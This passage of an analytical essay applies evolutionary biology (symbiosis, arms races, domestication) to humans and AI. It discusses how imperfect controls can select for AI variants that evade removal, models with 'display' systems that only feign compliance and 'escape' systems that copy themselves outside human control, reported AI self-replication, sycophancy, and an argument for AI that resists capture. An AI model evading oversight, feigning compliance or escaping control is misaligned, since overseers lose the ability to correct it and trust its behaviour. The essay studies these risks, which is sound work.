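To apply scaffolding to people, Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents onto a device for each of their children. Parents already do something similar when they hand down a phone with their apps and subscriptions on it. Under the law, each person and device would form a pair, and the pairs would vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Rainey thinks selection among the pairs would make people increasingly dependent on their devices, until the law was no longer needed.

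One could make a similar case for hammers, which also affect how people fare and pass from parents to children. Rainey replies that a hammer can't learn from its owner and respond, so AI would create dependence much faster. That is true, but quick learning also weakens inheritance, because a device that adapts to a child within weeks will soon retain little of what it learned from the parents.

Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but it can hardly be true of the evolution, since 35 cycles at 27 years per generation would take about 950 years. Another problem is that companies update their models for all users at once. In the experiment, this would be like replacing the green bacteria in every well with the same new strain several times per cycle. The wells would still differ in how many green bacteria they contained, but the strain would be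 the same in all of them. Families could differ in the personal records on their devices, so any inheritance would have to be mainly in those records.

People who inherited their parents' AI would also lose one of the other protections, because they could not leave it for a better one. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* reports no known natural case in which hosts choose their partners and also pass them directly to their offspring. The two conflict because choosing requires a supply of partners from outside the family. Inheritance does not guarantee a good partner either, since some wasps inherit parasitic bacteria. Rainey also warns that a government or a religious group could tamper with what parents pass on.

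### Three routes to a new individual

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg returned to the subject in a 2025 opinion piece. Its opening paragraphs, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), replace the family devices with one AI system that spreads through institutions worldwide. It doesn't reproduce, but it learns from people and influences them in turn. A summary in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labor in which people would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. It lists as early signs that AI already influences whom people date and which jobs they get, and that people are coming to depend on it. These are signs of coupled change, and they would be just as visible if no new individual ever formed.

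Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is more careful about this and separates three routes:

- **Route 1:** AI persists and improves without reproducing, and changes the conditions under which people live and have children.
- **Route 2:** AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, and some of them form lasting partnerships with people.
- **Route 3:** Parents pass AI on to their children, as in the 2023 proposal.

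Rainey places today's large language models on Route 1. Companies retrain and update them, so improvements carry over, but no offspring consist of a human and an AI together. Without such offspring there is no new individual, however much people rely on the technology. This description fits a chatbot run by one company better than the open models on Hugging Face, which have parent and child models. Even there, people copy the models, and a model's descendants have no connection to its users' descendants.

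On Route 2, humans and AI would be separate lineages with separate interests, and Rainey expects them to need safeguards such as sanctions and choice of partner, as other mutualists do. Route 3 is the clearest candidate for what Rainey calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces the new component from within itself. The contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils shows that one lineage can produce another this way, although the cancer became a parasite. If humans and AI did merge, the human side might not end up in charge.

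Businesses might reach that point sooner than families. They vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system that could be copied to a new site, where it would recruit and train new staff. A business can open several branches in a year, so selection among such firms could be far faster than selection among families. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* also focuses on organizations that replicate, because it is unclear how people and evolving AI lineages could otherwise merge.

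The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper sets out conditions without predicting that anything will meet them. Even if people and AI merged into one individual, they wouldn't necessarily think as one. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) ranks five levels of integration between people and AI, from using AI as an external tool to maintaining a shared memory of events with it. At the second level, which Shi considers common today, AI organizes information but people keep control of goals and judgments. Shi considers the fifth level "not established".

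### Are smartphones parasites?

In an article republished by Open Forum as *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks argue that people and smartphones started out as mutualists, since phones helped with maps, messages and information. As phones became hard to do without, some of the most popular apps began to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. Similar changes occur in nature, where mutualists can evolve into parasites and vice versa.

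Their best example is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes it cheats and bites its client instead. The client may then chase it away or stop visiting, which keeps the arrangement worthwhile for both. This only works if the client can detect the cheating and respond. Brown and Brooks think phone users have trouble doing either. Companies don't announce which features they designed to hold people's attention, and a person who needs a phone to reach the bank or a government office can't simply put it away. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice is not enough and favor collective limits, such as Australia's ban on social media for children.

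The point about detection is convincing and agrees with the calculations above. It is less clear whether phones really are parasites. A parasite leaves its host worse off on balance, and Brown and Brooks don't measure that balance in their article. They list lost sleep, mood disorders and weaker friendships among the harms, but a beneficial partner can also do some harm. For example, wasps pollinate fig trees, but their larvae destroy some of the ovules that could have become seeds. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown emphasizes how much phones have done for people with disabilities or diabetes. She and Brooks claim only that phones resemble parasites some of the time.

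The parasitic reading and the hopeful one both depend on how users would have fared without the technology, which neither establishes. Researchers could test this by paying randomly chosen users to give up an AI service for some months, then comparing their work, health and friendships with those of users who kept it. The effect would probably differ between users, as the effect of *Helicobacter pylori* does between carriers. Such a trial would still miss effects on society as a whole. Someone who gives up a phone while everyone else keeps theirs may be worse off, even if everyone would be better off giving it up together. Brown studies such situations as "cultural fitness traps".

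### Symbiosis as a goal

Some writers treat symbiosis as a goal, so they don't have to show that it already exists. Friederich, who wrote with Boudry on selfish machines, has argued that liberal democracies should aim for symbiosis with very advanced AI rather than alignment. By alignment he means that an AI system always tries to do what its operators want. He worries that such a system would give its operators enormous power, and that sooner or later one of them would use it to set up a lasting dictatorship.

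He would prefer AI with some goals of its own, including resisting capture by any person or faction. It would help people flourish, and people would freely accommodate its preferences. He bases this on institutions that outlast their members, such as universities with academic freedom or a constitutional court.

The danger he describes is real, but his remedy removes much of what protects a host in biology. An AI system that nobody can capture may also be impossible to punish or replace. If its designers got its preferences slightly wrong, people might have no way to withdraw from the arrangement. A constitutional court can defy a president and still answer to a constitution that voters can amend, so perhaps an AI system could be independent in the same limited way. The proposal would then depend on an amendment procedure that still worked when the AI system disagreed with the result.

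Chakraborty (2026) puts more weight on people being able to reverse or challenge the arrangement, which is one of the conditions of the paper's proposal, "conditional mutualism under governance". In the paper's simulations, a governed partnership scores well with almost no domination by either side. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, persistently low benefits, or AI that can't develop. Like the paper's stability results, these simulation results depend on its assumptions, so a regulator can't use them to determine how much governance is enough.

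The relation may be hard to keep reversible. A hospital or firm that no longer employs anyone who can do a job without AI can't credibly threaten to leave its supplier, even if its contract lets it leave at any time. Regular trials without the AI would show whether the organization could still manage on its own and how long it would take to recover lost skills.

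## What does the biology of arms races predict about AI?

A host that punishes cheats gives an advantage to cheats that are harder to catch. If hosts then get better at catching them, an arms race develops within the partnership. Biologists have a well-developed theory of such races, and people who write about an "AI arms race" often borrow its conclusions. But they use the phrase for at least three different contests, and the theory fits some much better than others.

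### What the theory predicts

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, classified arms races by whether the two sides have the same task and whether they belong to the same species. In an asymmetric race the sides have different tasks, usually attack and defense. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and those birds have become good at spotting a strange egg. In a symmetric race both sides do the same thing, as when males that fight over mates evolve to be larger. Dawkins and Krebs doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, because competing species tend to develop different habits instead of escalating.

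They described four possible outcomes:

- One lineage drives the other extinct.
- One lineage reaches its optimum and so keeps the other from reaching its own.
- Both lineages reach an optimum, as flowers and bees may have done.
- Neither lineage settles, and the race continues in cycles.

So if we know only that two sides are in an arms race, we can predict very little. To predict more, we have to know which side is under stronger selection. Dawkins and Krebs's best-known answer is the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, but a fox that loses only misses its dinner, so selection should be stronger on rabbits and they should stay ahead.

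This principle is weaker than it sounds. In a model by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, selection is stronger on the prey only when

b < (ap)² × (Ny / Nx) × (μy / μx)

Here, a is how often each predator attacks, p is the share of attacks that succeed, and b measures how much failed hunts shorten a predator's life. Ny and Nx are the numbers of predators and prey, and μy and μx are their death rates from other causes.

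Suppose a is 1, p is 0.5, b is 0.1 and the two background death rates are equal. With as many foxes as rabbits, the right-hand side is 0.25, so selection is stronger on the rabbits. With ten rabbits per fox, it falls to 0.025, and selection is stronger on the foxes. Rabbits now meet foxes so rarely that a rabbit's speed has little effect on how long it lives, while every fox still has to catch rabbits. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle. McLean and colleagues also found that the species with shorter generations isn't always ahead, so AI's speed alone would not decide a race with people.

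The life-dinner principle could apply to AI in either direction. Humanity may stay ahead because its survival is at stake. Or AI may stay ahead, because a variant that fails a safety check disappears, while a company that misses a bad variant usually loses very little. The second reading is closer to how biologists describe parasites and their hosts. According to the website Frozen Evolution, a parasite that loses the contest dies, but a host that loses generally gives up only some of its fitness.

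The rare-enemy principle suggests measuring how often each side's survival depends on the checks. If nearly every AI variant has to pass checks to survive, but hardly any company ever fails because it missed a bad variant, selection will be much stronger on the AI systems than on the companies' oversight methods. Regulators could reduce this imbalance by making it expensive for companies to miss bad variants.

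Writers also often borrow the Red Queen hypothesis, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 after studying how long groups of species last in the fossil record. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* describes the pattern he reported, in which a group's chance of going extinct does not depend on how long it has already existed. If species gradually became better adapted to a stable world, older groups should be safer. Van Valen argued that a species' enemies and competitors keep evolving too, so it has to keep changing just to do as well as before. The hypothesis is named after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

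*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that the explanation has been very influential but that the fossil evidence is disputed. It also stresses that enemies can keep evolving without escalating. In one laboratory experiment, bacteria became more resistant to a virus and the virus became more infective, until resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness so much that it was hard for them to evolve more. After that, both sides kept replacing one specialized defense or attack with another. When researchers put the same bacteria and virus in soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, there was no escalation.

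### Three contests called an AI arms race

| Contest | The two sides | What passes from one generation to the next | Theory that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Rival companies or states | Code, methods and know-how, often copied from the rival | Human strategic rivalry |
| Attack and defense | Hackers and security teams, both using AI | Malicious programs and methods of attack; security software and records of past attacks | Rivalry for what people decide, biology for which programs spread |
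| Oversight | People who oversee AI and systems that resist them | Weights, prompts and code; tests and rules | Biology if variants multiply by evading control, rivalry if one system plans |

Companies and states that compete to build AI are in a symmetric race. It differs from biological races in that the competitors' lineages are intermixed and, more importantly, the people in charge can see where the race is going. A tree in a forest puts much of its growth into its trunk because its neighbors would shade it if it stayed short. If every tree stayed short, they could all get the same light for much less wood, but trees can't foresee this or agree to limit their height.

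Theories of human rivalry handle this case better because they allow for agreements. Suppose that two companies each gain 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that a company that races alone gains 4 while the other gains nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If they sign an enforceable agreement that takes 2 from any company that races, a company that races gets 2 if the other holds back and −1 if the other races too. Holding back would get it 3 or 0, so it now does better by holding back in both cases.

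The numbers are invented, and agreements between states are hard to enforce, but rivals do sometimes reach them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited their missile defenses, and it lasted for 30 years. Hendrycks argues that competition leaves AI companies little freedom to be careful. That may be true of each company on its own, but this pressure is also the usual reason for wanting an agreement.

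Both theories are useful for understanding the asymmetric race between hackers and security teams. People choose the targets and write the programs, and the threat of prison can deter them. But much as in a biological race, the programs that defenders miss are the ones that stay in circulation and other hackers imitate. A general truce is unlikely because the attackers are numerous and mostly anonymous.

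The choice of theory matters most when AI systems resist human oversight. A single capable system that understood its overseers and planned around them would be a strategic opponent, and it could be dangerous without reproducing. Biology becomes relevant if there are many variants and the ones that evade the controls leave more copies. None of these variants would need goals or any awareness that people were trying to control it. A strategic opponent might accept a bargain, but a lineage can't, because any variant that stopped evading the controls would leave fewer copies than those that continued.

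### How imperfect control favors resistance

Müller and colleagues make the strongest biological argument about oversight. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they warn that an imperfect way of containing an evolving organism "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it gives the biggest advantage to the variants that evade it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria and pesticides favor resistant pests. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement of the paper by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, concludes that human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete".

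An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a billion AI copies are in circulation and a thousand of them have an inherited trait that helps them avoid removal. Each round of control removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the resistant ones. The survivors then multiply a hundredfold before the next round.

| Rounds completed | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
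|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 90,000 | 0.009% |
| 2 | 1 billion | 8.1 million | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1 billion | 729 million | 42% |
| 4 | 1 billion | 66 billion | 98% |

In each round, 90% of resistant copies survive but only 1% of ordinary ones do, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies rises 90-fold. Real copies would eventually run out of computers, but a limit that affected both kinds equally would not change their shares.

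After two rounds, more than 99% of the copies are still ordinary, and the control seems to work almost perfectly. One round later, nearly half are resistant. Overseers who wait until failures are common will therefore have little time to respond. They would do better to look for the few copies that survive and find out why.

Weak controls also select for resistance, but more slowly. *Consequences of benzalkonium chloride tolerance for selection dynamics* notes that antibiotics can favor resistant bacteria at less than 1/230 of the concentration that stops bacteria from growing. If a control removed 5% of ordinary AI copies each round and no resistant ones, the resistant share would take about 270 rounds to grow from one in a million to one half.

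Selection also depends on which signs people use to decide what to remove. In parts of Asia, farmers fight African swine fever by removing only some of their pigs. In Vietnam, they reportedly choose mostly by visible signs of illness, often without a laboratory test. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* warns that this may favor strains that make pigs less obviously ill, which can then spread for longer. Tests that catch only visible misbehavior in AI may likewise favor systems whose misbehavior is harder to see.

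When a control starts to fail, it can be hard to tell whether resistance is the cause. Whooping cough has returned in several countries that use a newer kind of vaccine. *Breakthrough infections and incomplete vaccine efficacy drive pathogen immune escape* suggests that the bacterium is adapting to the vaccine, but also lists better diagnosis, closer surveillance and fading immunity as likely reasons for the rise. A rise in AI incidents could similarly reflect better reporting or wider use.

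### What the argument needs

The calculation assumes a population that copies itself, passes on the differences that help some copies escape, and regrows from the survivors of each round. The argument changes a great deal if any of these conditions is missing.

Without regrowth, four rounds would reduce a billion copies to 10 ordinary ones and 656 resistant ones. The resistant share would still be 98%, but of only 666 copies. If a company replaced the deleted copies from a stored original after each round, the resistant share would start again at one in a million each time and never rise above 90 in a million.

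That is roughly how companies run chatbots today, since they make every copy of a model from the same stored weights. A control that works on one copy should therefore usually work on the rest. But a slower version of the argument applies to development, because a successor trained from a model that passed the safety tests may inherit whatever helped that model pass.

The resistant variants also have to exist in the first place. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* discusses this for bacteria engineered with a genetic "kill switch". Whether any escape depends on how often mutations disable the switch and on the size of the population. If a single gene controls the switch, some bacteria will almost certainly escape in a population large enough for field use.

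Suppose one AI copy in 100 million has a change that defeats a safeguard. A billion copies will then include about ten that escape. If a copy has to defeat two independent safeguards at once, with the same odds for each, there will be about one escape in every ten million populations of that size. *Coexist or eliminate?* makes a similar case for treating infections with mixtures of antibodies, because a bacterium would need several mutations at once to evade them all. But it adds that some bacteria can switch whole surface structures on and off, and so might escape without those mutations. Several safeguards on an AI system likewise give much less protection if one change can defeat all of them.

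Evading control may also reduce reproduction. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* describes a proposed HIV treatment that would set an "evolutionary trap", in which any mutation that lets the virus evade the treatment also makes it reproduce less well. If the AI copies in the example only double between rounds, the resistant ones increase 1.8-fold per round, but they too decline if resistance reduces their reproduction by more than about 44%. Control that is far from perfect can therefore eliminate a population, provided that even the best evaders lose more copies than they make. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Biology doesn't show that control must be "absolute and complete" to succeed, although that is a safer goal.

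There is evidence that AI systems can meet one of these conditions, which is making copies of themselves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". The studies don't show that the copies vary and compete over many rounds.

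Selection can act quickly when researchers supply all the conditions for it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents that did arithmetic for simulated money. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

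In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in a second market, which charged agents for every fragment of text they wrote, because the survivors were those prompted to skip their working. In eight of the ten runs of the second market, the whole final population descended from a single founder. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could be due to chance or to a bias in the rewording of prompts.

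The agents never learned the market's rules or how well they had done, so they could not have planned the results. Pilgrim and colleagues fixed the rules, so this was selection under human control. But accuracy still collapsed in the second market, which neither rewarded nor punished it. Controls on AI could have similar side effects if they penalize a trait linked to one that nobody is monitoring.

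Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for this kind of evolution directly. Their assessment would cover five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next
- whether anything changes them along the way
- what rewards or pressures decide which versions last
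- what access the system has to the outside world, such as cloud computers

They summarize these conditions in the question, "Can this system become a lineage?" A very capable model might fail to meet most of them, while a much simpler program might meet them all.

### When harsher penalties backfire

Müller and colleagues' argument also takes for granted that evasion pays better than obedience. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a model in which this depends on the size of the penalty. People judge each AI system, and one that they judge to be serving itself loses a share π of its copies. They judge wrongly with probability ε. The model has four types of system, which grow at these relative rates:

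- **Self-directed** systems ignore the rules: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- **Compliant** systems follow the rules, at a cost c: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- **Display** systems only appear to follow the rules, at a cost d: 1 − d
- **Escape** systems copy themselves outside human control, at a cost e: 1 − e

In Lo and Zhao's example, the error rate is 10%, and the costs c, d and e are 10%, 15% and 20%. Compliant systems grow fastest if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore the rules grow faster. Above it, display systems grow fastest because mistaken penalties slow compliant systems too much. At a penalty of 90%, compliant systems grow at a rate of 0.819 and display systems at 0.85.

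So imperfect control doesn't always favor evasion, and harsher penalties can be a mistake. The upper limit on useful penalties depends heavily on the error rate. If people judged wrongly 5% of the time instead of 10%, compliant systems would win at every penalty above about 11%. The model also makes the pessimistic assumption that display always fools the evaluators. If they sometimes saw through it, the range of useful penalties would be wider. In a situation like this one, improving the evaluations before raising the penalties would be better.

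### Forty years of computer viruses

Boudry accepts much of the argument about resistance. He thinks AI systems that went feral would be very hard to stamp out, and that attempts to do so would favor the evasive ones. But he expects a lasting race between attack and defense, not a catastrophe, and his main evidence is computer viruses. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognize it and update their software, which they do long before it has infected every computer. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition, yet after decades nothing truly catastrophic has happened.

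This is good evidence that people can live with self-copying software they can't eradicate, but weaker evidence about how much risk remains. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, 40 years without one would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of up to about 7%. The true figure for ordinary computer viruses is surely much lower, but we infer that from how those viruses work, and feral AI might work differently.

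People write computer viruses, so attackers and defenders have had roughly equal intelligence. Feral AI that could improve its own methods might upset that balance. Boudry answers that people would have "docile, well-aligned AIs" to hunt the feral ones. These could restore the balance if they were about as capable as the feral AIs, had enough computing power and could be trusted. We can't tell from the history of malware whether they would meet those conditions.

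Boudry also argues that arms races in general rarely end with one side winning permanently. He may underestimate how often this happens. Brockhurst and colleagues think that any two enemy species probably remain enemies for only a limited time. The parasite may wipe out its host, the host may evolve to get rid of the parasite, or the parasite may die out as conditions change. Finished races are also easy to overlook, because no pair of enemies is left to study. Even among the newts and garter snakes, the snakes seem to have won in some places, although both species still live there.

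Extinction is much rarer than victory, so Boudry's point is stronger if it is only about extinction. But permanently losing control to AI would be a catastrophe for people even if everyone survived.

The races that ended in extinction suggest that the malware comparison would fail if defenders didn't have time to adapt to a new threat. The frogs had only just encountered the chytrid fungus, and many of the large mammals had only just encountered human hunters. Brockhurst and colleagues expect new encounters to produce especially strong selection, but strong selection can't save a species that dies out before it can adapt. Computer defenders, by contrast, started with the crude viruses of the 1980s and improved along with them, and an update can now reach millions of computers within days.

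Feral AI would resemble malware if the first systems to escape were weak and defenders could practice on them. It would be more like the fungus if the first system to escape were already far beyond anything defenders had faced. Boudry's precedents against such a sudden leap don't include anything that can redesign itself, so we can't use them to estimate how fast an AI that could do so would improve.

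The outcome of an arms race also depends on whether the winning side needs the losing side to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems sometimes break down together, and people help restore them. If AI can't recover without people, it can't drive them extinct. As the human population shrinks, each breakdown destroys more of the AI population, which gives people a chance to recover. If AI can restore itself and keep growing without people, either side can win. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times, changing only the random timing of the breakdowns, and humans won within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. That percentage depends on the parameter values they chose and isn't a forecast, but it shows that luck can decide a close race. Today's computer viruses are closer to the safer case, in which AI needs people, because they stop spreading when people stop maintaining the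 computers.

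## Is training an AI like domesticating an animal?

Boudry expects that people will need docile AI to hunt down feral AI. Boudry and Friederich think developers are making AI docile in much the same way that people domesticated animals, most famously by turning wolves into dogs. Their critics answer that no breeder ever had to control an animal that was becoming cleverer than its owner. Knowing what domestication did to animals would help in judging between them, but that question is not fully settled.

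### What counts as domestication?

Biologists distinguish domestication from taming. A tame animal has become used to people during its own life, but its young start out wary. Spengler and colleagues therefore count a change as domestication only if a population passes it on to its offspring.

AI training has features of both taming and domestication. It changes one model, much as taming changes one animal, but every copy of that model starts out with the change, and a successor built from its weights may keep it too. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists this inheritance of acquired traits among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms.

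Biologists disagree about what else domestication requires. Under the most common test, which Boudry and Friederich adopt, people must control the population's reproduction. House cats barely pass, because most choose their own mates. Spengler and colleagues recount a debate in which the biologist Michael Purugganan made control part of a new definition, and Charles Clement, who studies Amazonian crops, objected that domestication doesn't need it.

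The archaeologist Melinda Zeder puts more weight on mutual benefit. In her account, people influence a species' reproduction and care to secure something they want, and the animals or plants do better than their relatives outside the relationship. Spengler and colleagues object to making human benefit a condition. Rye probably began as a weed in fields of other crops. If domestication required a benefit to people, rye would have become domesticated when farmers found a use for it, even if the plant hadn't changed. Spengler and colleagues prefer to treat domestication as inherited adaptation to surroundings that people have altered, whether or not anyone gains from it.

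In 2025 the geneticist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues proposed a test under which a population is domesticated if it can currently live only in human surroundings and can sustain itself there. Kohl objects that a population could then become domesticated without evolving. House cats live only around people in Europe, but in Australia, where they have plenty of prey and no competitors, they thrive in the wild. *Response to: Towards a universal definition of ‘domestication’* (Spengler and Oliveira, 2026) adds an example from New York State. Conservation has brought coyotes back there and feral cats have become rare in the forests, so under Lord's test, protecting coyotes would make cats more domesticated.

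The choice of test can reverse the verdict on AI:

| Test of domestication | Chatbots that companies run today | AI that copies itself on people's computers without permission |
|---|---|---|
| People control its reproduction | Yes | No |
| People influence its reproduction, and both sides gain | Only if both sides gain | No |
| It has inherited adaptations to human surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| It can live only in human surroundings and sustains itself there | No | Yes |

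Lord's test excludes broiler chickens because they can't keep up their numbers without human help, and it would exclude today's chatbots for the same reason. But the test includes bed bugs, so it would also include a program that spread by itself through people's computers. We can therefore infer little about AI's safety from the word "domesticated" unless the speaker explains which test AI passes. Control of reproduction is the most useful test for predicting how AI will behave, because whoever controls reproduction decides which traits spread.

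### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to repeat the domestication of the dog, using silver foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev died, described it in *American Scientist* in 1999. It began with 30 males and 100 females. Once a pup was a month old, an experimenter tested it every month by offering it food by hand and trying to stroke it. The researchers bred only the tamest foxes, typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that any lasting change would be genetic.

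Foxes in the tamest class, which the researchers called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked people's hands like dogs. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population by 1999.

The breeder's equation helps explain this speed. The tamest 5% of males would score about 2.1 standard deviations above the average and the tamest 20% of females about 1.4, so S is roughly 1.7. Trut estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation. Tameness could therefore rise by 0.6 standard deviations per generation, 20 times as much as under fairly strong selection in people. The real rate was probably lower, since the researchers can't have picked the tamest foxes every time.

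Belyaev's institute also successfully bred a line of foxes for aggression toward people. Control over breeding makes animals gentle only if the breeders want gentle animals.

The foxes also became famous because some had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, as many domesticated animals do, although the researchers had selected only for tameness. This seemed to show that a set of traits comes with tameness. In 2020, however, Lord and her colleagues traced the founding population to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Several of these traits already existed in farm foxes before Belyaev began.

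Their critique weakens the claim about ears and tails much more than the claim about behavior. It also shows why the starting population matters. A newly pre-trained AI model has learned from human writing, which is full of kindness and obedience but also fraud and revenge. Training for obedience largely strengthens or weakens behavior the model can already produce, so it may leave traces of the behavior it weakens.

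### Methodical and unconscious selection

Charles Darwin would have called the fox experiment methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal and chooses parents to reach it. He contrasted this with unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. In *On the Origin of Species*, he described two flocks of Leicester sheep that came from the same stock. Their owners had kept them pure for more than 50 years, and nobody suspected either owner of wanting a different breed, but the flocks came to look like different varieties.

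Unconscious selection can also preserve traits that nobody values if they occur in the same animals as valued traits. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026) write in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* that this may make unconscious selection a more powerful source of change than methodical selection. They read Darwin as placing methodical, unconscious and natural selection on a continuum.

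AI developers practice both kinds of selection by people. When they train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, they know what they want. But they also keep and imitate the models that customers like, and customers tend to like flattery. Boudry writes that AI has become "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic" and takes this as evidence of how strongly people select for obedience. That seems right, but flattery can harm the people who select for it, so the sycophancy is also evidence that domestication can go wrong even without blind selection.

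### The case for calling AI domesticated

Boudry and Friederich base their view on who controls reproduction. People at OpenAI decided what to build when they made GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2015 that a system that didn't do what people wanted "would be severely unfit and soon die out".

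Some researchers don't expect competition to produce selfish AI, because developers and customers both prefer obedient systems. They point to aviation and nuclear power as precedents. Early critics of nuclear power expected competing suppliers to let safety standards slip, but it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. If an army breeds AI to kill efficiently and controls every copy, that AI is domesticated in their sense, just as fighting dogs are. They claim only that AI won't become selfish against the wishes of the people who select it, and those wishes may themselves be dangerous.

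### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues criticized the domestication view in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Boudry answered in a letter, and they published a reply in July. Boudry has continued the argument in longer essays.

Their main objection is that breeders selected traits that have no effect on human control, such as fur color or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control."

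This is not quite right as a description of animals. Belyaev selected foxes directly for how easily people could handle them, and generations of dog breeders did the same with dogs. The HUN-REN Centre acknowledges in its announcement of the paper that breeding has made animals more controllable. But no breeder has made an animal more intelligent than people, so the history of animal breeding doesn't resolve the concern about intelligence.

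Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that these computers now easily beat the best human players but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

A chess program can get better without becoming harder to control, but it can only play chess, and improving at that doesn't help it understand its programmers. An AI agent that gets better at writing software or negotiating may also get better at finding flaws in the rules that restrict it, whether or not it wants power.

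Biologists have a standard way to predict what happens when selection for one trait affects another. In a simplified version, the change in obedience per generation is

t − k × s

where t is the strength of selection for obedience and s the strength of selection for intelligence. The number k says how much the traits conflict. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if every gain in intelligence brings an equal loss of obedience. If k is 0.3, obedience declines whenever selection for it is less than 30% as strong as selection for intelligence.

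For chess computers, k is close to zero. Müller and colleagues think it is well above zero for general AI, and their reply to Boudry describes a trade-off between usefulness and control. For instance, an agent that has to ask permission at every step is easy to control but tedious to use. Neither side has measured k, and it could also be negative, because a more intelligent model may better understand what people want from it.

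In the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, selecting agents for writing less also made them less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and the amount written was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was still 0.78 among the agents that the researchers removed at random, so it came from the language model itself and not from selection. Researchers could similarly compare many AI variants, before anyone selects among them, to see whether ability and obedience conflict.

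### What if thousands of people do the selecting?

Müller and colleagues also object that the domestication view assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, websites may later select for engagement, criminals for skill at attacking computers, and spammers for the ability to get past filters. Müller and colleagues think selection by so many different groups looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

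Boudry answers that different preferences should pull AI in different directions, as the preferences of many independent breeders did with early crops and dogs. He argues that this makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. If a company breeds an addictive chatbot, he blames the company, as he would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette.

Having many breeders is different from having none, and the difference matters for assigning responsibility. But people with different goals may still share some preferences. Dog owners wanted very different dogs, but hardly any wanted one that was expensive to feed. Similarly, a hospital, a bank and a spammer would all like their AI to cost less. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most users of AI pay for or limit the amount of text it produces, so there may be pressure toward shorter output almost everywhere. This pressure can reduce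 accuracy wherever nobody checks the answers.

### What can outward tests miss?

Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will likewise have to judge them by their behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but gives the same answer as before, that breeders managed without understanding genes.

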